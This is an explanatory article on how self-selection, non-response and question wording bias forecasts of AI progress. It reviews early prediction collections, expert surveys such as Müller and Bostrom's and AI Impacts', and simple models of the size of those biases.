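# Self-selection and the accuracy of AI forecasts

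## How a group's membership can bias its forecasts

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is usually a date or a probability, such as the year by which some level of AI has an even chance of existing, or the chance that a system passes a given test by next June. Forecasters call the long-range kind a timeline, and a short timeline puts the event soon. Forecasts also differ in which event they predict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual term in surveys, generally means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review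 for the RAND Corporation, gives 2047 as the median date for HLMI in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It gives about 2033 as the median date for AGI, under a less demanding definition, on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026.

Most published forecasts about AI come from people who think the subject is important enough to spend time on. This is an example of self-selection, in which people choose whether to join a group or answer a question, and those who do may differ from those who don't. An average of their forecasts therefore reflects both their knowledge and the traits that led them to take part. People who expect little from AI may choose to work on other things, which would make the average forecast too early. But some participants may have joined because they noticed something real before others did, and the people who stayed out also selected themselves, so their views may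 be biased too.

### The groups

| Group | Who belongs to it | How people get into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | Researchers who aim at general intelligence directly | They choose a subfield that appeals mainly to people who think the goal feasible |
| AI safety and effective altruist circles | People who study or read about the dangers of advanced AI, many of them from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good | Most come because arguments about AI risk convinced them |
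| Forecasting-site users | People who post probabilities on sites such as Metaculus, which score them | They volunteer and pick their own questions |
| AI company staff | Employees of the firms that build leading models | They apply, the firm chooses, and many then hold a financial stake |
| Other AI researchers | Published researchers with no commitment to AGI | They chose AI as a career, and surveys hear from those who reply |
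| Superforecasters | People with high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments | Organisers pick them by score, mostly on geopolitical questions |
| The public | Adults in general-population surveys | Pollsters invite them, and the willing answer |
| Declared sceptics | People who argue in public that AGI is far off or its dangers exaggerated | They take a position and attach their reputation to it |

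Such groups can make widely different forecasts. An August 2026 survey by the AI company Anthropic covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of the company's own staff. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do but different expectations for the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

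Hopeful people may apply to AI companies, Anthropic's staff may see from the inside how fast the models improve, or working there may have changed their minds. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less. This supports the explanation that staff have a different experience of AI, but the gap could also reflect the kind of work they do.

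"Optimism" in this literature means expecting AI soon, which is different from expecting it to go well. Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, about a "night and day" gap between a wary public and hopeful AI insiders over whether AI will be good for people. Many people in AI safety circles expect AI soon and dread it, so they count as optimists about timelines.

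Five things can pull a group's average forecast away from what a well-informed person picked at random would say: who joins, who answers a given survey, which questions get asked, who stays, and how members influence one another after joining. Influence among members is not a form of selection, though its results can look the same from outside.

### Who joins

The standard argument comes from *Selection bias from optimistic experts* by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on the future of AI. AI Impacts argues that a person's timeline depends on their knowledge of AI and on somewhat independent factors, such as general optimism or their reading of technological history. People who start out hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and within the field, those who think human-level machines are feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Experts should therefore give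 earlier dates than random people with the same knowledge would. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can survey that comparison group. AI Impacts put the bias of AGI researchers at up to two decades relative to other AI researchers, but conceded that expertise might explain the same difference.

This bias doesn't require wishful thinking. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, proved that when rational agents start from different beliefs and pick the action that looks most likely to succeed, they more often overestimate its chances than underestimate them. Suppose a student compares three equally promising fields, misjudges each by a random amount, and enters the one that looks best. Even though the errors average zero across the three fields, the student overrates the chosen field by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Van den Steen also found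 that such agents overestimate the precision of their own estimates. People who choose a field this way would therefore tend to be both too optimistic about it and too confident in their estimates.

Sorting people into groups does not bias the overall average if every group forecasts equally often. AI Impacts points out that bias arises when some groups make far more predictions than others, as they do in AI. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers.

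### Who answers

A second filter operates when a questionnaire arrives. Non-response bias is the error in a survey when people who do not answer hold different views from those who do. For an average it has a simple form:

bias = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) says that a low response rate causes little bias if nonrespondents think like respondents. *Against All Odds* makes the equivalent point that no bias arises when people's answers are uncorrelated with their chance of responding. Researchers have not settled whether surveys with lower response rates have larger biases in practice. An older analysis of 59 studies found very little connection, while a more recent one of 69 papers found that bias shrinks as the response rate rises.

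For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent 549 survey invitations in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They defined HLMI more loosely than later surveys did, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The reply rate was 65% among people who had attended AGI conferences, 29% among the hundred most-cited AI authors and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 in the AGI group and 2050 in the other two. If the most-cited authors who didn't reply would have named dates 20 years later, on average, than those who did, the formula gives a bias of 0.71 × 20, or about 14 years, in that group's average.

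Differences in response rates also changed the pooled result. AGI conference attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, and the median forecast was 2040 both for them and for the whole sample. They may have been more willing to respond partly because they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted or organised the conferences.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea would not reply. At least one such person, the philosopher and long-standing AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then sent personal emails pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, and three did. The two most-cited authors among them expected HLMI earlier than their group had, and the third person's date fell between that group's median and its much later mean. These answers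 don't support the worry, but they come from only three people, and the views of the 25 who still didn't reply would matter most.

Interest in the topic is the most likely reason that people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* tested, across five topics and five populations, whether interested people cooperate more and whether paying respondents weakens that tendency. The National Research Council describes a clear case from American time-use surveys. People who do volunteer work also answer surveys more readily, so their share of the samples grew as response rates fell. The difference persists within demographic groups such as age and sex, so the usual statistical corrections cannot remove it. An AI survey could similarly overrepresent people who think about AI a great deal.

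Self-selection bias need not be large, however. *Assessing self-selection biases in Facebook-recruited online surveys* (Donzowa, Perrotta and Zagheni, 2025) analysed 120,184 questionnaires on COVID-19 from eight countries. Respondents were recruited through adverts with different pictures, ranging from people exercising outdoors to a woman in a face mask. If the topic attracted worried people, the mask picture should have led to different answers. The picture made no significant difference in 20 of 32 statistical models, and its effect was minimal in the others. However, all the respondents had clicked on an advert, so the comparison leaves out everyone who scrolled past.

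Experts may underrate the effect of self-selection. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts when computers with subjective experience might arrive and what they thought their peers would answer. AI research and policy experts guessed that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. One explanation the report offers is that the survey attracted people with short timelines and participants did not allow for this.

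### Which questions get asked

Some forecasts never enter the record because nobody asked for them or wrote them down. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example. Ten people, none of them biased, write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and a collector records their predictions. The others have no reason to mention it. The median of all ten views is about 2050, but the median of the five recorded ones falls in the 2020s.

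Collectors can make a similar mistake when they choose which answers to count. In one early collection, several predictions of "70 years" came from a group whose members had apparently chosen between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. Only the "within 70 years" answers were counted as predictions, so the date came largely from the question. Müller and Bostrom made a milder version of this mistake in their survey by leaving people who ticked "never" out of their averages. On the question of when high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, 28 of 170 people ticked "never". Counting those answers as later than any date would move the median from the middle of the remaining 142 answers to about their 60th percentile.

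AI Impacts guessed that the median date in volunteered statements is less than a decade earlier than the median in surveys. Surveys should have less self-selection bias, since people mostly agree to take part before seeing the questions, and replying takes far less effort than writing a book. Forecasting sites have a separate problem because they must define "AGI" in terms a judge can check, as Sarma and colleagues note. Such a definition is narrower and easier to meet, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

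### Who stays, and what members do to one another

A group's average forecast can change when members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If five members expect AGI in 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, the average is 20. If the two with the longest timelines leave, it drops to 15. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described this effect in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), comparing it to a gas that cools as its fastest atoms escape. He had seen it happen on a mailing list, where a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list shifted substantially to the left. A December 2022 forum post, *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*, applied the idea to effective altruism after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the movement.

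Researchers can test such a claim only if they have earlier answers from the people who left, as they do in panels that question the same people repeatedly. The National Research Council notes that researchers can compare leavers with stayers on their first-round answers, which they cannot do for people who never replied.

Unlike self-selection, influence after joining changes individuals' views. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. Averaging forecasts reduces error less when the errors are correlated. For example, if 100 forecasters have individual errors with a standard deviation of 10 years, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1 year when the errors are independent, but 7.1 years when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, adding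 another thousand similar forecasters would barely reduce it.

Agreement alone is poor evidence of influence, since the forecasts of people who read the same news will move together anyway. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined whether the errors of AI language models had spread into Metaculus forecasts. Shifts in the Metaculus forecast correlated with the direction of the models' predictions at 0.20, but the correlation disappeared once the analysis accounted for both moving towards the truth.

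### A simple model

The argument about joining becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that

forecast = truth + error from missing evidence + personal leaning

with all three in years. Leanings average zero over the whole population and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years. Only the most optimistic tenth join the group. The mean of the top tenth of a normal distribution lies 1.755 standard deviations from the centre, so members forecast about 17.5 years too early. The other nine tenths must balance them, and so lean about 2 years late.

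Suppose now that members have all the available evidence and outsiders lack some of it, which makes outsiders' dates later. The two groups are equally wrong when the missing evidence adds about 15.6 years to outsiders' dates. If it adds 10 years, outsiders are 12 years late in total and still closer to the truth than members. If it adds 30 years, outsiders are 32 years late and members are more accurate.

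| Standard deviation of leanings | Delay from evidence outsiders miss | Members' average | Outsiders' average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 10 years | 17.5 years early | 12 years late | 29.5 years |
| 10 years | 30 years | 17.5 years early | 32 years late | 49.5 years |
| 15.1 years | none | 26.5 years early | 3 years late | 29.5 years |
| none | 29.5 years | correct | 29.5 years late | 29.5 years |

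Three of these rows have the same 29.5-year gap between members and outsiders. The members' error accounts for nearly all of the gap in one row, the outsiders' error accounts for all of it in another, and both groups are far off in the third. The size of a gap therefore does not show which group is wrong, and a larger gap is not evidence that the more unusual group is wrong.

The bottom two rows show two kinds of selection in pure form. Selection on optimism means people join because they already leaned towards expecting AI soon, for reasons unrelated to evidence. Selection on information means they join because they saw or understood evidence that others had missed. Real groups presumably contain both, often in the same person.

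The model is crude, and it matters a lot that it treats leaning as the only thing that decides membership. Real people also join because of a friend, a salary or a taste for mathematics. If the correlation between leaning and whatever decides membership is 0.5, the members' bias halves to about 8.8 years. With 10 years of missing evidence, the outsiders' forecasts are then 11 years too late, so the members are more accurate, which reverses the earlier result for this case.

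Leanings also need not average zero across the population. *Futures with Digital Minds* raises the possibility that social or professional pressure keeps people from voicing short timelines, in which case the ordinary view would lean late. By the same arithmetic, a group of declared sceptics made up of the most doubtful tenth of the population would forecast 17.5 years too late, however well its members knew the subject.

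### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can separate the cases, but no AGI forecasts have resolved yet, which Sarma and colleagues list among the basic limits of the field. For now, the comparison has to rely on resolved questions about smaller things, such as whether a model would reach a certain test score by a certain date.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always saying 50% earns 0.25. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the full set of questions, and the best language model in the comparison scored 0.161. Someone who always gave the right answer a probability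 of about 71% would match the community's score, and about 60% would match the model's.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of 20 events is well calibrated at that level if 14 of them happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be not very useful. If 30% of all questions resolve as yes, a person who says 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21.

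Calibration is more direct evidence of selection bias than the Brier score, because it shows whether a group's probabilities are too high or too low, which the Brier score hides by squaring the errors. A group biased toward early dates should also overestimate the chances of near-term milestones, giving 60%, say, to things that happen 30% of the time. A group that misses evidence of fast progress should give probabilities that are too low. If people with short timelines are well calibrated on next year's milestones, it is harder to argue that they have a large bias toward early dates.

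A good record on resolved questions makes bias in a group's forecasts less likely but doesn't rule it out. Sarma and colleagues caution that calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. Someone who is sober about next year's test scores can still get carried away about 2040. AI outcomes also tend to be correlated. In a year of fast progress, most milestones arrive early and everyone who leaned towards early dates scores well on them all, so twenty resolved questions from the same year may amount to only a few independent tests.

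## AGI researchers and the first collections of AI predictions

The suspicion that self-selection distorts AI forecasts grew out of a collection of predictions published in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, paid for the work. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to the 1950s. Only 95 implied a date for human-level AI.

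In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) converted each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. They then tested two old jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, fit the predictions better. About a third of expert predictions (21 of 62) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added no value in predicting when AI would arrive.

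### Volunteered dates and survey answers

A reader raised the problem of selection in a comment on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the forum post that presented the collection. The reader proposed separating people who had chosen to publicise their views from those who had answered a survey, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it.

Sotala (2013), in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, tried this with a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Michie had asked computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of the 63 who answered, one chose 10 years, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50 and 26 chose more than 50. Nearly three quarters therefore chose 50 years or more, much longer than most of the volunteered predictions.

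Enough time has passed to check the answers to Michie's poll. The 17 people who chose 10 or 20 years were wrong, the 20 who chose 50 were at least a little early, and the 26 who chose more than 50 were right. The MIRI collection has six public predictions from before 1980. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, all six put human-level AI less than 30 years ahead, so all six were wrong. Six is a tiny sample, and Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years, but in this early case the people who volunteered a date did worse than the people who answered a poll.

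### The spreadsheet error

According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), a misread spreadsheet produced the finding that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. If the finding had been right, there would have been no difference for selection or expertise to explain. Their data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison.

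Armstrong then compared the predictions by field. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

### The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, which left 65 predictions. It recorded each one as the first year by which the person implied that human-level AI would probably exist. This rule can make people look more pessimistic than they are. Someone who says that AI will certainly exist by 2100 counts as predicting 2100, even if they think it will probably exist by 2040.

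| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The "two decades" in AI Impacts' estimate of the bias comes from the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts found that the gap grows from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least 60 years between the least optimistic. The AGI group differs mainly in having few people who think human-level AI is very far off, as one would expect if such people avoid the field.

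These numbers are rough. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, explains that a colleague sorted people into groups quickly, using general knowledge and some web searches, and probably already knew some of their predictions. The predictions also span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier. The figure for "others" is especially uncertain because it is the median of six predictions, so one or two people can move it by decades. AI Impacts gives it as 2101 in one table and 2062 in another.

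Other evidence supports the gap between AGI researchers and the rest of the field. In interviews that AI Impacts used for comparison, the median predicted date was 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College attended mostly by researchers outside AGI, 82% of 123 voters said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference, whose median date for a machine passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human) was 2040 (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). They wrote that the two results broadly agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the 82% at AI@50.

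Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee made the largest of these comparisons in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In the summer of 2018 they approached random attendees at three conferences, and got 119 complete answers from two mainstream AI conferences and 45 from a conference on human-level AI. They asked when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that people are paid for. After adjusting for job, region and gender, they found that attendees of the human-level AI conference expected the four harder scenarios in roughly half the time that the other attendees did (46% to 54%, if the paper's logarithms are natural).

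The same attendees gave narrower ranges between their 10% and 90% dates than everyone else. For a single system able to do 99% of human tasks, their range was 47% as wide and their predicted wait was 46% as long. They were about as uncertain as everyone else in proportion to the wait, so their answers for that scenario show little sign of the overconfidence that Van den Steen's model predicts for people who choose a field because it looks promising.

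### AI Impacts' argument for a bias of decades

AI Impacts went from these gaps to an estimate of how wrong the published dates are. The argument has four steps:

1. Optimists are more likely to enter AI, and especially AGI.
2. The gap between two groups is probably the most that selection can account for, since planning errors and wishful thinking would push in the same direction.
3. Most of the bias belongs to the smaller group, because the larger group's opposite bias is spread over many more people.
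4. AI and AGI researchers make most of the recorded predictions, so the combined dates are too early, by roughly decades.

The idea that optimists enter the field fits the evidence for AGI, but the evidence is less convincing for AI as a whole. If optimists go into AI, outsiders should give later dates than AI researchers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found the opposite. His AI and robotics experts had median dates of 2065 and 2061 for human-level machines, while 548 non-experts had a median of 2039. The non-experts were also self-selected, probably for interest in AI, because Walsh recruited them from readers of an online article about a poker program that had beaten professionals. Even so, the result means the six "others" in the MIRI collection can't stand in for the public.

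A survey at a 2011 Oxford conference on machine intelligence fits the idea that the event people choose to attend can matter more to their forecasts than their profession. The 35 respondents gave a median date of 2050, and the answers of philosophers, AI researchers and other academics hardly differed. Anders Sandberg, one of the survey's organisers, wrote in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) that it was a small study of a self-selected group and "doesn't prove anything in particular".

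The gap between the dates predicted by AGI researchers and those predicted by their colleagues is an upper limit on selection bias only if nothing pushes the AGI researchers' dates later. Expertise might do that, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it "could go either way". Suppose selection for optimism makes AGI researchers' dates 30 years too early, but daily contact with the difficulties makes them 12 years later. The gap is then 18 years even though the selection bias is 30. The gap also doesn't measure any error that both groups share. If everyone who speaks publicly about AI predicts dates 10 years too early, the gap stays the same.

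**Is most of the bias in the smaller group?** If selection is the only difference between the groups, and leanings average zero across the field, the arithmetic is simple. For a group that makes up a share p of the field,

group's bias = (1 − p) × gap

and everyone else has a bias of p × gap in the other direction. If AGI researchers are 5% of the field, an 18-year gap makes them 17.1 years too early and their colleagues 0.9 years too late.

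But the formula assumes that the field as a whole is close to the truth, which is the weakest part of the argument. In a large group, random errors cancel out, but the group's size doesn't correct for evidence that most members have missed. Later surveys of AI authors give some reason to doubt the assumption. Their median date for human-level AI, as listed by AI Impacts, moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Whatever the true date is, at least one of those medians is wrong by six and a half years or more. The median also moved towards the dates that AGI researchers had been giving, as it would if they had noticed something early, although this doesn't prove that they had.

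Grace considered whether the distributions of the two groups' forecasts could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers were underestimating the work ahead, their predicted waits should all be shorter than the wider field's by some fraction. If selection explained the difference, their forecasts should resemble the early part of the wider field's. Expertise might narrow the range of dates or rule out some dates. These patterns look alike with so few predictions, so Grace concluded that the data couldn't distinguish between the explanations, but she found it hard to imagine that selection played no part.

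The claim that the combined dates are early by decades seems too strong, even if the rest of the argument is right. The median of all predictions since 2000 was 2042, only nine years before the median for AI researchers outside AGI. To get an error of several decades, one must assume that the six "others" were close to the truth. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the mix of AI and AGI researchers shifted the combined date by about a decade, and that nobody knew whether this made it less accurate.

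### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom surveyed such groups in 2012 and 2013, asking each the same question at nearly the same time, so their answers can be compared. Besides the three groups already described, they invited participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom doubted large claims about progress. The last three columns give each group's median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI.

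| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, about half the gap in the MIRI collection. Their mean dates were almost the same, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors. A few very distant dates raised both means, so the AGI conferences had evidently attracted some people who thought HLMI was a long way off. The groups' unequal reply rates made little difference. The average of the four medians is 2045 when weighted by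 the number of people who replied and 2048 when weighted by the number invited.

Nonresponse within each group matters more. Müller and Bostrom had urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Dreyfus, who refused, had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, so he was a prominent member of one of the groups surveyed. Only 7 of the 170 respondents said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance, whereas 41% of the voters at AI@50 had chosen "never". The AI@50 question set a much higher bar, but the difference could also arise if skeptics like Dreyfus declined to answer.

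The follow-up emails could not settle this. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 11 people from the philosophy conference and 17 of the most-cited authors, and three replied. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased towards early dates, and the Greek association because they couldn't tell which members had answered the original survey. Two of the replies came from the most-cited group, and their dates for even odds averaged 2025, 25 years before that group's median.

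If 70% of the authors who had not responded expected HLMI later than that median, two replies drawn at random would still both be earlier 9% of the time. These two replies were also not random. They came from people who answered a personal email, and who may have been more like the original respondents than like Dreyfus.

In the AGI group, where 39 people did not answer, the reply rate alone limits how far the missing answers could move the median. If all 39 would have given very late dates, the true median would be at about the 78th percentile of the recorded answers, and if all would have given very early dates, at about the 24th. In the other three groups fewer than half replied, so the missing answers could in principle put the median anywhere.

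In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed a more eminent group, fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about when superintelligence would arrive, and presented their answers as a refutation of Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. None said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. But Müller and Bostrom's respondents had expected HLMI around 2040 to 2050, with superintelligence probably following within 30 years, so most of them would also have chosen "more than 25 years". Stuart Russell, one of the fellows who chose that answer, co-wrote the reply to Etzioni, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

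### The early dates in late 2026

Some of the AGI researchers' more specific predictions can now be judged. The median predictions of the 21 attendees whom Goertzel and colleagues surveyed in 2009 were 2030 for AI that performs like a third-grade pupil, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for science worthy of a Nobel Prize. As of late 2026, AI models handle third-grade schoolwork easily, so the 2030 median was too late. One respondent had foreseen that progress in language processing might let AI do this without being as intelligent as a child.

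The Turing test forecast is harder to judge. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that when participants asked about the test, the organisers told them to imagine one lasting an hour, because a chatbot might trick its way through five minutes. Current models easily manage the normal social conversation that the organisers seem to have had in mind. If that counts as passing, the median forecast was at least 14 years too late.

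Whether AI has reached the Nobel milestone depends on who is judging. Most of the Anthropic staff surveyed in August 2026 expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, 15 years before the median date, but they are also a selected group.

So a group that AI Impacts described as probably "highly selected for being optimistic" was too pessimistic about at least one of its milestones, and perhaps all three. This is weak evidence about AGI researchers in general, because it comes from 21 people and the same advances in language models affect all three milestones. But it counts against the idea that their dates were simply too early.

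The predictions of human-level AI are still unresolved. The 10% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2020 to 2024, passed without a machine that could do most human professions, but a 10% forecast should fail nine times in ten. All four of their 50% dates are still at least 13 years away.

Newer forecasts don't settle which group was more accurate either, because they are split in much the same way. The early 2026 Metaculus median for AGI, about 2033, matches the AGI researchers' old median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. That is within a year of the old median for other AI researchers, though the definitions differ. The AGI researchers' median in the MIRI collection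 will prove more accurate than the other AI researchers' if human-level AI arrives before 2042, and less accurate if it arrives later.

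## Surveys of published AI researchers and who answers them

One remedy for self-selection is to choose a group in advance and ask everyone in it. AI Impacts has tried this with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey the organisers looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They wrote to about 20,000 people and got 2,778 answers, a response rate of 15% by their count.

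Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, explains in the *FAQ* on its methods (2025) how the organisers tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers announced the survey beforehand, sent many reminders and paid respondents around $50 each. They also had test respondents think aloud while answering draft questions, to find out how people understood them.

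Surveying published AI researchers avoids some of the self-selection that shaped the early collections of forecasts, because the organisers choose the questions and nobody has to volunteer a date. But people still decide whether to make a career in AI and whether to reply.

### What the researchers predicted

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents when HLMI would be possible, and told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The resulting date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, even if few people named that year. For example, if three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the resulting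 date is 2047.

| Survey | Venues | Answers | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last column comes from a separate question about occupations. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One difference is that, before forecasting full automation, people who got the occupation question had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the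 last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task".

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents supply years or probabilities, and this second effect of wording is easier to measure. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so this 17-year difference is not due to self-selection. It is almost as large as the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI collection.

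Comparisons between surveys should therefore use similarly worded questions. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which the probability of HLMI would reach fixed levels, and their AGI conference attendees gave a median of 2040. A decade later, AI Impacts asked the broad field the same kind of question and also got 2040, even though it defined HLMI more strictly. The exact match is a coincidence, because the surveys combined answers differently, but the field had clearly moved a long way towards the dates that AGI researchers used to give.

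The date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in the sample doesn't seem to explain this. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original two, and a constant self-selection bias would cancel out when comparing surveys. ChatGPT could have changed who found the invitation interesting, but the simpler explanation is that researchers changed their minds. That also suggests they had little basis for the 2022 date. Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

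AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations moved earlier again. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. Because the previous survey had recorded a 13-year shift in 15 months, the new answers were probably already out of date.

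### The dispute over non-response

Critics have focused on the survey's results about risk. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, or 10% in one version of the question. Answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares researchers' answers with those of AI models, reports that among 1,321 researchers who answered one version, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% and the mean was 16.2%.

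When Grace posted a summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), on a forum for effective altruists, a reader objected that 85% of the people invited had not answered. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. Scientific American published an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which discussed the effective altruist movement's growing focus on AI as a threat to humanity.

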